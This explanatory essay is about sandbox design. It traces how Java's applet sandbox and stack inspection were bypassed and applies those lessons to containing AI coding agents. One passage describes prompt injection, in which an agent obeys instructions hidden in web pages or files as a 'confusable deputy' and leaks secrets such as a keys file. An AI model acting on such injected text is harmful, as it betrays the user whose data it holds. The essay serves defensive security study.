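# Why language-level sandboxes failed, and what that implies for containing AI agents

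## What a sandbox is and where its boundary can lie

A sandbox is an environment that runs untrusted code while limiting which files, network addresses and other resources that code can reach. It is needed when useful code from an untrusted source has to run close to valuable data. In 1996, a web page could carry an applet, a small Java program written by a stranger, which the visitor's browser downloaded and ran on the same computer that held the visitor's letters and accounts. In 2026, a programmer can give a task to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs commands on the machine where the programmer keeps source code and access keys. Much of what the agent runs also comes from strangers, or from the AI model itself. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining such code under Linux, lists shell commands proposed by the model, scripts from package registries and third-party plugins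 among the things that agents routinely execute without human review.

Either program could run safely on an empty computer, but a coding agent needs code to work on, so the untrusted program has to receive some of the valuable data. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the word confinement for letting a borrowed program work with data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Confinement requires two kinds of limit. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, treats them separately. One limit protects the rest of the machine from the agent. The other controls what the agent sends over the network, and it is the only limit that can prevent the agent from leaking a secret it needs for its job.

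Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran the agents in a sandbox. He recruited the respondents through his own contacts, a start-up community and his university, and he treats the figure as anecdotal.

### What happens when a program opens a file

Suppose that Ana keeps her passwords in a file called keys.txt, and that a program she has just downloaded tries to open it.

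Once started, the program is a process, which the US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure computers (1985) define as a program in execution. Each process has its own address space, the set of memory locations it can read and write, and the processor blocks attempts to access memory outside it. So the downloaded program cannot read Ana's passwords from her text editor's memory, even while the editor has keys.txt open.

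The program cannot control the disk directly. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, has full control of the processor, memory and devices. To access a file, the process makes a system call, which gives the kernel the name of an operation and a few arguments in a fixed format. To open keys.txt for reading, for example, it passes the file's path and specifies read access. The kernel then either grants access or returns an error. Operating systems keep the number of system calls small. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) gives the example of the "read" call on Unix-like systems, which handles almost every attempt to read stored data. The exception is memory mapping, which makes a file appear as part of a process's memory.

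On an ordinary desktop, the kernel will grant the request from Ana's downloaded program. The kernel usually checks which user a process is running for, and this process is running for Ana, who may read her own files. Sandboxes exist largely because Ana may do things that she wouldn't want a stranger's program to do in her name.

A container gives a group of processes a reduced view of the machine. On Linux, namespaces give the group its own file tree, process list and network interfaces, and control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. If a process in the container tries to open keys.txt, the attempt fails because the file doesn't exist in the container's file tree, unless someone has put it there. The container's processes still make their system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine.

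A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The program's system call goes to that kernel, which searches a simulated disk rather than Ana's real one. A program on the real machine, called the virtual machine monitor, simulates the hardware. Full virtual machines use a lot of resources, so cloud companies often use microVMs, which run a stripped-down kernel and little else. Prasakis notes that Amazon's Lambda service runs customers' code in microVMs.

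### How much has to be right

Security engineers compare such arrangements by asking what each one depends on. The trusted computing base is all the code and underlying hardware that must be correct for a security boundary to hold. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) contrasts it with the much larger amount of software that can misbehave without affecting security. The paper adds that a failure outside the trusted computing base may make the system deny legitimate access, but never makes it grant access it should have refused. So if a bug in some component could let the downloaded program read keys.txt, that component belongs to the trusted computing base, whatever its designers intended.

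"Trusted" here means relied upon, not necessarily trustworthy. The Department of Defense also pointed out that correct code is not enough, because enforcement depends on administrators entering the right settings. If Ana copies her whole home directory into a container, even a flawless container won't protect those files from code running inside it.

Saltzer and Schroeder explained why the trusted computing base should be small in their list of design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces for a university course in *Principles*. Normal use reveals most bugs because they get in somebody's way, but it can leave a bug that opens an improper route to a file undiscovered for years, because ordinary users never try improper routes. Finding such a bug takes line-by-line inspection, which people can only do for a small and simple design.

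The same list includes the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs to examine when a privilege has been misused. The downloaded program has all of Ana's permissions, which is far more than this principle allows.

### Four places to stop the same request

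An AI agent can take the place of the downloaded program. It is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. Pirch and colleagues adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An ordinary program, the agent framework, sends the model a text containing the user's task and a description of the available tools. The model returns more text. If that text contains a tool call, the framework parses it, carries it out, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or a step limit is reached. Because the model has no direct access to the disk, a request by Ana's agent to read keys.txt has to travel from the model's output through the framework, often through a language interpreter, and then to the kernel. A designer can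 try to stop it at any of these stages.

**The model's own inclination.** Developers can train a model to leave password files alone, or Ana can instruct it to. This boundary holds only if the model responds correctly to every text it receives, including text written by an attacker. In prompt injection, an agent reads text in a web page, file or message as data but obeys it as an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces this weakness to the input format, in which trusted instructions and untrusted material reach the model as a single stream of tokens. Relying on this boundary makes the model part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that a checker which correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves an attacker the other 1%, and that nobody can prove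 a language model will always enforce a rule, as is sometimes possible for conventional code. A well-behaved model makes attacks rarer but can't guarantee security, and an attacker who can try many phrasings needs only one to succeed.

**The agent framework.** Here ordinary code inspects the tool call before carrying it out. It might compare the path with a list of permitted folders, or show Ana a prompt and wait. This is more reliable than the model's inclination because the check gives the same answer every time. But many things must be correct for it to work. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a framework with strict permission checks, lists its own trusted computing base: the managers inside the framework, the policies for each outside service, accepted add-on modules, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, and the human operator when approving something.

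Frameworks also tend to lack the narrow interface that an operating system provides. Pirch and colleagues compare them to software from before operating systems, because an agent may read a file through several tools, such as the Unix commands cat, grep and sed, and a malicious add-on can replace a trusted tool with its own. In all four agents they examined, the code controlling file access ran at the same privilege level as the code processing input, so a fault in the input code could undermine the access control.

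Agents often write and run short programs, and the sandbox boundary can lie in the language runtime, the software that executes them. A language-level sandbox uses the runtime and its libraries to restrict untrusted code from inside the same process. Java's Security Manager, for example, approved or refused sensitive operations such as opening a file. The check can take account of which piece of code is behind a request, a distinction the kernel does not make within a process. The boundary holds only if the interpreter or compiler is correct, along with every library routine that can reach a file or alter the runtime's own records. The sandbox and the untrusted code share an address space, and the kernel gives both the same permissions, so a single faulty routine can let the untrusted code do anything the process is allowed to do.

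**The operating system or the hardware** can enforce the boundary. With a restricted process or a container, the kernel blocks forbidden system calls regardless of what has gone wrong in the model, the framework or the interpreter. Web browsers adopted this approach when they moved the handling of web pages into processes with few permissions. The trusted computing base then excludes all software above the kernel, except whatever sets the policy, but it still includes the kernel itself, which is large. *TCB and code safety*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, states that many kernels have millions of lines of code and that one compromised device driver compromises the whole kernel. Smaller kernels are possible. *AgenticOS* (2026) cites seL4, whose relatively small code base made it feasible for its developers to prove its isolation and access control mathematically.

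Code in a virtual machine can't reach the host's kernel directly, so an attacker has to break the virtual machine monitor first. Prasakis considers this stronger than a container. He leaves open how it compares with the restrictions Apple's kernel can place on a process, because that depends on the attacks considered and on how well each mechanism is built.

Boundaries at the lower of the four levels generally require less code to be correct, because each boundary also relies on the layers beneath it. The *Agent libOS* list of such code includes the host operating system, while a kernel's list includes no agent framework. The amount of code isn't the only consideration, however, so the lowest boundary isn't always the right choice, as an incident at a computer company in the 1970s shows.

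### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

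Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when written and became wrong later, when the staff added the licence. The compiler then held authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of the user who had started it, and could not indicate which of them a given request relied on. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

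An agent that is allowed to read keys.txt on Ana's behalf and also takes in text from web pages is in much the same position as the compiler. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

### Meaning against size

Tymshare's operating system worked as designed. It used a file name and a licence to make its decision, and both were valid. To decide correctly, it also needed the information that this output belonged to the user and not to the compiler, but that information existed only inside the compiler.

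Sandbox designers have long faced a trade-off over where to put the boundary. A boundary close to the program can take the meaning of an action into account, but it depends on a lot of code and so can fail in many places. A lower boundary can fail in fewer places but has less information for judging an action. Suppose Ana asks her agent to change an old password, and the agent opens keys.txt to do it. On another day, a sentence hidden in a web page might induce the agent to open keys.txt and post the contents somewhere. The system call that opens the file is identical in both cases. As *AgentWall* (2026) notes, containers and virtual machines restrict the environment but are not designed to consider whether a particular command or file access suits the user's task.

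Christodorescu and colleagues give an example in which the loss is greater. A user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers track their work. Least privilege would allow the agent to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else with the user's account. This rule is nearly impossible to write in terms of mouse clicks and keystrokes. A limit on network addresses can't express it either, because it can only allow or block GitLab as a whole. The rule makes sense only at a level where the software can recognise an "issue" and a "comment", and it has to change when the user asks for something else.

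Tymshare tried giving the lower layer more information, and the low boundary began to acquire the complexity that had been the reason to distrust the high one. Its engineers added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rule for whether a program could open a file had grown to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission made a previously safe program unsafe, and each new restriction broke a legitimate program.

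Hardy's preferred solution was for programs to refer to files by capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a token for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file has no token for it, so the operating system doesn't need to infer anyone's intentions. Hardy reported that systems built this way were usually smaller than conventional ones, though he was the senior architect at a company that had built one. Most systems that agents run on today use conventional permissions. For those systems, *Sandlock* fairly describes the remaining problem as deciding which policy to enforce at which level, since Linux already has plenty of isolation mechanisms.

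## 1995 to 2003: Java's applet sandbox and how stack inspection works

Sun Microsystems released the Java language in mid-1995 with HotJava, a web browser that could download and run applets. Netscape soon announced that it would build Java into version 2.0 of Navigator, the leading browser of the time. Both browsers used a language-level sandbox, so an applet ran inside the browser's own process. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, pointed out two advantages. A runtime that separates programs by the types of their data, instead of by address space, fits easily inside another program. It is also faster, because an applet can call the library without switching between processes.

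In Java 1.0, code on the local disk was trusted and could do whatever the user could do. Applets from the network were untrusted. In Navigator, they could not open files and could connect only to the server they had come from. The Security Manager enforced these limits. Before opening a file, the library method called the Security Manager, which either returned, allowing the operation to proceed, or threw an exception, an error that interrupts the program. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal that began the Security Manager's retirement, Java 1.0 had only eight packages with names beginning "java.", so it was feasible to check every sensitive operation this way.

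### What protected the Security Manager

The Security Manager was a Java object in the same memory as the applets it restricted. A private variable in the library's System class pointed to it, and if that variable was empty, the library skipped its checks. Four mechanisms had to stop applets from emptying the variable and escaping the sandbox.

Type safety means the Java runtime allows only operations that suit a value's type. A program can't treat a number as a memory address or read past the end of an array. Private variables and methods build on this, since code outside a class has no legitimate way to name them. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) explains that Java protected system calls in the same way. Only the runtime could make one directly, and other code had to go through a few entry points that contained the security checks.

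Applets arrive as bytecode, the instructions that a compiler produces from Java source. An attacker can write bytecode without using the compiler, so a verifier in the runtime checks every possible path through each method and rejects the code if the types don't agree. Class loaders find the code for each class name and keep an applet from substituting its own version of the System class. They also label each class with its origin so that the Security Manager can tell an applet from local code.

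Sun's *HotJava: The Security Story* called these mechanisms "layers of interlocking facilities". They mostly relied on each other, so a failure in one could defeat the others, contrary to what "layers" suggests. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. An applet is allowed to clear a variable in one of its own classes. If a fault elsewhere makes the runtime mistake the System class for the applet's class, the same instruction clears the variable that points to the Security Manager. The verifier accepts the instruction, and the rule about private variables doesn't apply, because the runtime treats the variable as the applet's own.

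The verifier could not establish type safety by itself. In Java, a method that expects an array of fruit will accept an array of apples, and might then try to put a pear in it. Whether this happens depends on what the program does when it runs, so the runtime has to check each such assignment. Dean and colleagues noted that security therefore also depends on the code that performs these checks being correct.

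### The Princeton findings of 1996

Dean, Felten and Wallach of Princeton University studied HotJava, Netscape Navigator 2.0 and version 1.0 of Sun's Java Development Kit (JDK), using source code that Sun gave them. Some of the flaws they found were careless mistakes. HotJava kept the address of its web proxy, the machine that relays a browser's traffic, in a public variable. An applet could change the address and route the user's unencrypted browsing through any machine the attacker chose.

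Another flaw came from a more understandable assumption, that name servers give correct answers. An applet was allowed to contact only the server it came from. To enforce this rule, the browser looked up the addresses of that server and of the machine the applet wanted to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists had an address in common. But whoever owns an internet domain controls its name server, so an attacker could supply a list that passed the test. Dean and colleagues built an applet that used this flaw to reach machines behind a company's firewall.

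David Hopwood found that a malformed package name could make the Java runtime load code from anywhere on the local disk, and the runtime trusted code stored there. Netscape's browser cached downloaded files on the same disk, so an attacker's file could be loaded from the cache as trusted code.

The most serious flaw let an applet create a class loader, which applets were not supposed to do. The code that initialises a class loader threw an exception if an applet tried to create one. The Java language guaranteed that this code would run and that the applet could not ignore the exception, but the bytecode verifier did not enforce that guarantee. Bytecode that no Java compiler would produce could therefore end up with a working class loader. An applet with its own class loader could make one class name refer to different classes in different places, which defeated type safety. It could then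 read or change almost any variable in the system, including the Security Manager's private ones. The flaw also reopened the hole in the network rule that Sun and Netscape had already patched.

Patches could deal with individual bugs, and the paper's analysis of the design has lasted better. Dean and colleagues measured the Security Manager against the three requirements for a reference monitor, the component through which every access decision in a secure system should pass. Programs must always invoke it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be possible to verify. Java failed all three:

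- Library programmers had to remember to call the Security Manager, and if they forgot, the operation went ahead. HotJava's method for reading environment variables had no check at all.
- The class loader flaw allowed tampering.
- Verification was impossible in any strict sense, because Java had no formal definition of what its programs mean and nobody had written down a precise security policy to compare them with.

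Java also had no identified trusted computing base. Its security depended on the verifier, the interpreter, scattered parts of the library and, in HotJava's case, a whole browser working together. The authors concluded that Java in its current form could not easily be made secure. They expected more flaws to turn up, and more did for many years. They added that competing systems would probably have fared no better under the same scrutiny.

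### Permissions for each piece of code

Sun's next changes addressed a different complaint, that dividing code into trusted and untrusted was too crude. Some applets had good reasons to open files, so JDK 1.1 introduced signed applets. If an applet carried a digital signature from someone the user's computer recognised, the runtime gave it the same full access as local code.

Java 1.1 expanded the library with, among other things, database connections, calls to programs on other machines, and reflection, which lets a program examine and manipulate classes while it runs. All trusted code acquired these powers, whether it needed them or not. OpenJDK gives this as the reason for the redesign in Java 1.2, which applied the principle of least privilege. It treated all code outside the platform's own library as untrusted by default, and users or administrators could grant specific permissions to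 individual programs. Sun hoped this would also limit the damage from mistakes in non-malicious programs, which the original sandbox was not designed to do.

In *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2* (1998), Gong and Schemers explain how they built the system at Sun. A permission usually names a target and an action, such as reading any file in the folder /tmp. One permission can imply another, so code that may read everything in /tmp may also read /tmp/README.txt. A policy file assigns permissions according to where code came from and who signed it. In one of their examples, any applet from Gong's web page, signed or not, may read and write files in /tmp and connect to machines at sun.com.

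The runtime then places each class in a protection domain, a group of classes that share an origin and a set of permissions. A class belongs to exactly one domain and stays there. The runtime makes the domain's permissions read-only so that nobody can add to them later. Permissions from different policy entries add up, so code with two recognised signatures gets the permissions in both signers' entries.

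Java did not apply the principle of least privilege to its own library, whose code all belonged to a single system domain with every permission. Gong and Schemers suggested dividing this domain so that file-handling code could not access the network and a mistake in one part would do less harm. Oracle's later *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* still describes one system domain for all the code that ships with the JDK.

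### How stack inspection decides

When permissions are attached to code, the system needs a rule for whose permissions count when an operation involves several pieces of code. An applet can open a file only by calling a library method, which may call others, and the last of these calls the operating system. If only the last method's permissions counted, any applet could open any file, because the library is allowed to do anything.

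Before Java 1.2, a method that performed security checks had to include its own test for whether its caller was an applet. Gong and Schemers considered this fragile, because an applet might have called the method indirectly, through other methods. Java 1.2 moved the decision into one component, the access controller, which the Security Manager consulted by default.

The access controller uses the call stack, which lists the method calls still in progress, from newest to oldest. When one method calls another, the runtime adds a frame that holds the new method's working data and its place in the code, and it removes the frame when the method returns. Each frame belongs to a method, each method to a class, and each class to a protection domain, so the runtime can look up the permissions of every frame.

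By default the controller grants a request only if every frame on the stack has the permission, so the effective permissions are the intersection of the permissions of all the domains involved. An applet therefore gains no permissions by calling the library, or when the library calls it, as happens when the window system calls the applet's drawing code.

Taken alone, this default would prevent the library from doing its work. A trusted method sometimes needs a file for its own purposes while serving an applet that may not read it. For such cases the method can call doPrivileged and pass it a block of code to run. It thereby takes responsibility for what the block does, and the controller ignores the permissions of everyone who called the method. To check a permission *p*, the controller proceeds as follows:

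1. Start with the newest frame.
2. If the frame's domain does not hold *p*, refuse the request and throw an exception.
3. If the domain holds *p* and the frame has called doPrivileged, grant the request and stop.
4. Otherwise go to the next older frame and return to step 2.
5. If no frames are left, apply the same test to the permissions that the thread inherited when it began.

Let frame 1 be the oldest frame on the stack, frame *m* the newest, and frame *k* the newest one that has called doPrivileged. The controller grants *p* exactly when the domains of frames *k* through *m* all hold *p*. If no frame has called doPrivileged, the domains of all the frames must hold *p*, and so must the inherited context.

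The controller checks frame *k* itself, so an applet that calls doPrivileged cannot gain a permission its own domain lacks. Privileged code also cannot pass its permissions to an applet by calling it, because the applet's frame is then newer than *k* and the controller checks it first.

The inherited context in step 5 prevents an applet from evading the check by creating a new thread. A thread is a separate line of execution within a program, with its own stack that starts empty. If an applet created a thread that ran only library code, the applet would not appear on the new stack. The runtime therefore saves the creator's security context when the thread begins, including any context the creator had inherited. Gong and Schemers regarded a child thread as a continuation of its parent. They argued that without this rule, a child could have access its parent lacked, and programmers would have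 to take special care whenever they created a thread. A doPrivileged call in the new thread still ends the search before it reaches the inherited context.

Browser makers disagreed about what to do when a search reached the end of the stack without finding either a privileged frame or an unauthorised one. Wallach and Felten report that Netscape 4.0 refused the request, while Sun's and Microsoft's systems granted it. Even fully trusted code therefore had to request its privileges before using them in Netscape's system.

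Walking the stack takes time. The alternative was to update the current permissions at every method call, which Gong and Schemers rejected because programs call methods far more often than they request protected resources. On a Sun workstation in 1997, checking the longest chain they tested, which crossed 22 domains counting repeats, took about 334 microseconds. Without their optimisations, such as examining each distinct domain only once, it took about 1,400 microseconds.

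### A font file, with and without doPrivileged

Oracle illustrates doPrivileged with fonts. Suppose an applet needs a font to display some text, but the font is in a file that the applet isn't allowed to read. The window system calls the applet's drawing method, which calls the font library, which calls the code that opens files. That code then calls the access controller to check whether it has permission to read the font file. The real stack would contain a few more library frames, but they wouldn't affect the result.

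| Frame, newest first | Domain | Holds the permission? | Without doPrivileged | Font library calls doPrivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-opening code | System | Yes | Continue | Continue |
| Font library | System | Yes | Continue | Stop and grant |
| Applet's drawing method | Applet | No | Stop and refuse | Not examined |
| Window system | System | Yes | Not examined | Not examined |
| **Verdict** | | | **Refused** | **Granted** |

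Whether the second outcome is safe depends on what the font library puts inside the privileged block. If the applet supplies a font name and the library looks it up in its own font folder, the applet can get only a font. But if the library opens any file path the applet supplies, the applet can ask for Ana's keys.txt. The access controller would grant this too, because it would find the same frames in the same order. The library would then be a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler.

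Stack inspection improves on what Tymshare had. The compiler could have written its usage statistics inside a privileged block and the debugging output outside it. Directing the debugging output to the billing file would then have failed for any user who had no right to that file. By default, the deputy loses its extra authority when it serves a caller with less, and a programmer has to restore it explicitly in the code. But every privileged block in the library became part of the trusted computing base, so programmers had to get each one right, even when a hostile caller chose the arguments.

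Gong and Schemers report that features of Java occasionally stopped working while Sun was introducing the new system, with its stricter default, and that these failures made their colleagues re-examine which code needed its privileges.

### Stack inspection as a proof

Critics called stack inspection ad hoc because it seemed to depend on how one runtime arranged its memory, and it was unclear what principle the search followed. Wallach and Felten responded by translating stack inspection into a logic of authentication that Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin had designed for reasoning about access control.

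The logic has statements of the form "P says s", meaning that one may act as though P supports s. It also has "A speaks for B", meaning that if A makes a statement, one may assume B supports it too. In Wallach and Felten's translation, a stack frame speaks for the code it is running, and the code speaks for whoever signed it. If local policy allows that signer to use a resource T, the signer speaks for T. A frame that enables its privilege for T adds the statement Ok(T), which means that access to T is acceptable in the current context.

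When frame F calls frame G, G receives the statement "F says Ok(T)". If G then calls H, H receives "G says that F says Ok(T)". A request succeeds if the runtime can derive Ok(T) from such a statement. This requires every frame in the chain of quotations to speak for T, so a single applet in the chain prevents the derivation. In the font example, the library makes the statement Ok(T) itself, so the applet that called the library is not in the chain and its lack of authority doesn't matter.

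Wallach and Felten proved that their decision procedure always gives the same answer as stack inspection, and that whenever it grants a request, a proof of Ok(T) exists in the logic. They conjectured the converse, that it never refuses a request for which a proof exists, but could not fully prove it. If the conjecture were false, some legitimate requests would fail, which is less dangerous than granting illegitimate ones. With the translation, a compiler could also pass the security state from method to method as an extra argument, so the runtime would not need to search the stack. They called this security-passing style.

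These proofs concern authority that passes from a caller to the code it calls. The translation has no rule for the data a call returns.

### When untrusted code has already returned

In *Stack Inspection* (2002), Fournet and Gordon tried to establish what the mechanism guarantees about a whole program. They worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft used stack inspection in its own Common Language Runtime. They began with two common claims that they thought needed qualification: that stack inspection lets careful developers state their security requirements easily and precisely, and that everybody else can ignore it.

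Their model is a very small programming language in which each piece of code carries a set of permissions. At any moment, *S* is the set belonging to the code that is running, and *D* is the set that would pass a stack inspection. *D* is always contained in *S*. When the program enters code with permissions *R*, three things can happen:

- On entry, *S* becomes *R*, and *D* becomes *D* ∩ *R*.
- If the code grants itself permissions *T*, as with doPrivileged, *D* becomes *D* ∪ (*T* ∩ *S*).
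- On return, *S* and *D* go back to what they were before the call.

The last rule creates the gap. Fournet and Gordon give the example of a trusted function that asks an untrusted one for a file name and then displays that file. The runtime will stop the untrusted function if it tries to read a file itself, but the function can return the name of a secret file. When the trusted function opens that file, the untrusted frame has already left the stack, so all the remaining frames have permission and the check succeeds.

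The guarantees they could prove are correspondingly narrow. Untrusted code can do nothing dangerous if it runs entirely alone and contains no privileged block that exceeds its permissions, but a fixed set of permissions would achieve the same without stack inspection. For a program that mixes trusted and untrusted code, they proved that the untrusted part cannot cause a security failure if the trusted part discards the untrusted part's results. The proof does not extend to programs that use those results, and most programs call a plug-in to get a result.

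A programmer can sometimes close the gap by checking the value that untrusted code returns, for instance by confirming that a file name lies in the expected folder. This is much harder when the value is an object. Untrusted code can put a file name inside an ordinary library object and return it to a trusted program, which later calls one of the object's methods. The program may be unable to see what the object contains. Exceptions cause a similar problem, because by the time a trusted program handles an exception, the runtime has discarded the stack frames that would show where it came from.

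Fournet and Gordon also showed that stack inspection affects programmers who never think about security. Compilers often save memory by discarding a method's frame when the method's last action is to call another method. If the discarded frame belongs to an applet, the stack no longer shows that an applet was involved, and a request that should fail can succeed. Copying a short method's code into its caller, another common optimisation, can also change which permissions apply. Compilers for runtimes that use stack inspection have to restrict both techniques.

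### Remembering what has run

In *Access Control based on Execution History*, Abadi and Fournet (2003) proposed that code should continue to limit a program's rights after it returns. The runtime keeps a set of current rights. Whenever a piece of code runs, the runtime removes any current rights that the code lacks, and it does not restore them when the code finishes. If A calls B, B returns, and A then calls C, C runs without the rights that B lacked.

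They illustrate this with a trusted program that asks a plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes it. The plug-in, which has no file permissions, returns the path of a password file. Under stack inspection, the program deletes the password file. Under the history-based rule, running the plug-in removed all file permissions from the current rights, so the deletion fails even though the programmer never considered the danger.

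A program must take an explicit step to regain its rights. Abadi and Fournet describe two patterns, Grant and Accept. Grant resembles doPrivileged because it lets trusted code restore some of its own rights for the length of a block. Accept has no direct counterpart in Java. The program runs the untrusted code inside an Accept block, checks the result, and recovers rights it had before when it leaves the block. By using Accept, the programmer takes responsibility for the result. In the plug-in example, the program should check that the file is a temporary one before leaving the block.

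History-based rights are never larger than those from stack inspection, provided each piece of code has the same permissions under both schemes and no code explicitly restores rights after an untrusted call. An existing program would therefore be at least as secure after switching to the history-based scheme, though it might throw more exceptions. The runtime could also keep the current rights in an ordinary variable, which would free compilers from most of the restrictions on rearranging the stack. Abadi and Fournet had tried out parts of the design but had not built it into a complete runtime, and they gave no detailed performance measurements.

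Acharya and Edjlali had already presented Deeds in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (1997). Deeds was a mechanism for Java that based access decisions on history, with policies that users could write and combine.

The main objection to the history-based rule is that it blocks too much. Pistoia, Banerejee and Naumann accept that stack inspection is flawed because code no longer on the stack can influence a sensitive operation, but they point out that the history-based rule may stop authorised code from running. For example, a word processor that calls a plug-in to choose a toolbar colour might then be unable to save the user's document, although the colour has nothing to do with the file. The programmer can fix this with an Accept, but after many such failures may start adding Accepts without checking anything, which restores the behaviour of stack inspection. Abadi and Fournet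 expected few existing libraries to need Accepts, because trusted libraries seldom relied on less trusted code in 2003. That estimate seems reasonable for libraries, but less so for applications built around plug-ins.

A more exact method would track the data, marking the plug-in's colour and file name with their origin and removing rights only from operations that used them. Fournet and Gordon developed a version of their small language that tracks such dependencies, and proved that whether a security failure occurs in it does not depend on the untrusted code, a guarantee that stack inspection lacks. This method would have been much harder to combine with searching the stack on demand, because the runtime would have to record a security context for every value. Abadi and Fournet considered the wider family of such methods, known as information-flow control, and judged them often too restrictive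 and impractical for general-purpose runtimes. Java kept stack inspection, and its access checks still used it when Holzinger and colleagues examined them in 2016.

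## 2003 to 2013: how the bypasses accumulated

Fournet and Gordon had worried about untrusted code that returns a dangerous value and leaves the stack before the check happens. Over the next decade, attackers seldom needed anything so subtle. They mostly looked for library methods that skipped the stack inspection or gave them a way to turn it off.

The best evidence for this comes from Holzinger and colleagues, who collected 87 public Java exploits, programs that use a flaw to get past a security limit. The flaws' entries in the public vulnerability catalogue date from 2003 to 2013. The researchers ran each exploit under Java's default Security Manager and checked whether the variable pointing to the Security Manager was empty afterward. They manually tested the few exploits that had a different aim. They discarded those they could not get to work, cut the rest down to the essential lines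 and merged duplicates, which left 61.

Fifty-six of the 61 were full bypasses, which let the attacker's code do anything the user running Java could. Three leaked information, and two only tied up the machine.

The researchers then split each exploit into reusable steps, such as "load arbitrary classes". They found 27 steps that depended on a flaw and 10 that used Java's normal features. From these they derived nine weaknesses, each present in at least a tenth of the exploits.

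| Weakness | Exploits (of 61) | What the attacker's code did |
|---|---|---|
| Use of restricted classes | 32 | Called dangerous internal parts of the library |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | 31 | Obtained classes that the class loaders should have refused |
| Definition of privileged classes | 31 | Added a class of its own with every permission |
| Reflective access | 28 | Reached private methods and variables through reflection |
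| Confused deputies | 22 | Made a library class pass on a call |
| Caller-sensitive methods | 22 | Profited from a check of the immediate caller alone |
| Method handles | 21 | Used the alternative to reflection that Java 7 introduced |
| Serialization and type confusion | 9 | Supplied an object that was not what it appeared to be |
| Privileged code execution | 7 | Ran in a way that passed any permission check |

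The counts add up to 203, so the average exploit used more than three of the nine.

The Holzinger collection is a poor guide to what criminals were using, however. Of the original 87 exploits, 52 were demonstrations written by Security Explorations, a Polish research company. Its technical report of November 2012, *Security Vulnerabilities in Java SE*, explains that the research covered only a few areas, chiefly reflection and class loaders, so those areas are prominent in the table. *Twenty years of Escaping the Java Sandbox* (Eauvidoum and disk noise, 2021) cites a 2013 study of 120 Java vulnerabilities by Gorenc and Spelman, who found that unsafe reflection was the most common flaw but that attackers most often exploited type confusion. The collection does show well how each kind of failure worked and how attackers combined them.

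### Checks that looked at one caller

Many library methods checked only their immediate caller, rather than the whole stack, and let a request through if that caller belonged to the library. Holzinger and colleagues call a method caller-sensitive if its behaviour depends on its immediate caller. The security of these methods depended on the assumption that a request from library code was the library's own.

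That assumption failed whenever library code passed on a request from other code. Suppose an applet tries to get a class that it isn't allowed to load. If it calls the lookup method directly, the method identifies the applet as its caller and refuses. But the applet may find a library helper that accepts a class name and looks it up. If the applet calls that helper, the lookup method's immediate caller is a trusted class, so the lookup succeeds and the helper returns the result to the applet. A full stack inspection would have found the applet one frame further down.

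The helper is a confused deputy, and its code may contain no obvious mistake. In nine of the exploits, the deputy was a class with a method that invoked any method the caller named, but always on the deputy's own object. Any caller could use it to invoke any static method in the library, because Java's static methods belong to a class and reflection ignores the object it receives when invoking them. The code nevertheless appeared to let outsiders call only the deputy's own methods.

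Four other exploits relied on a mistake in how the runtime identified a method's immediate caller. Java 7 added method handles, which are direct references to methods that a program can store and call. When the runtime looks for the caller, it has to skip the stack frames that implement method handles. It failed to skip one of them, which belonged to a wrapper method in a trusted class, so it treated the wrapper as the caller of any caller-sensitive method reached through it.

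### Restricted classes

Some classes in Java's library were too dangerous for applets to use at all, such as one that could read and write memory directly. Sun put these classes in restricted packages (named groups of classes), and the class loaders refused to load them for untrusted code. Code that did obtain a restricted class could usually call its methods without a permission check, because Sun assumed that unauthorised code would never obtain one.

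Thirty-two exploits used restricted classes, usually by loading one, getting hold of its methods and calling them. In 22 cases, attackers did this to define a new class of their own with every permission. That class then had permission to remove the Security Manager in the ordinary way.

An applet could reach one restricted class, SunToolkit, without exploiting any flaw. A public variable held an object whose class descended from SunToolkit, and Java lets any program get an object's class and then the parent of that class.

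Holzinger and colleagues describe this protection as capability-based, because any code that held a restricted class could use it. Hardy had recommended the same principle after the episode with Tymshare's compiler, but each of his tokens stood for one file, while a restricted class could give power over the whole runtime. In a very large library, there were many ways for code to obtain such a class and accidentally give it away. Holzinger and colleagues would have preferred an ordinary permission check inside each dangerous method.

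### False objects

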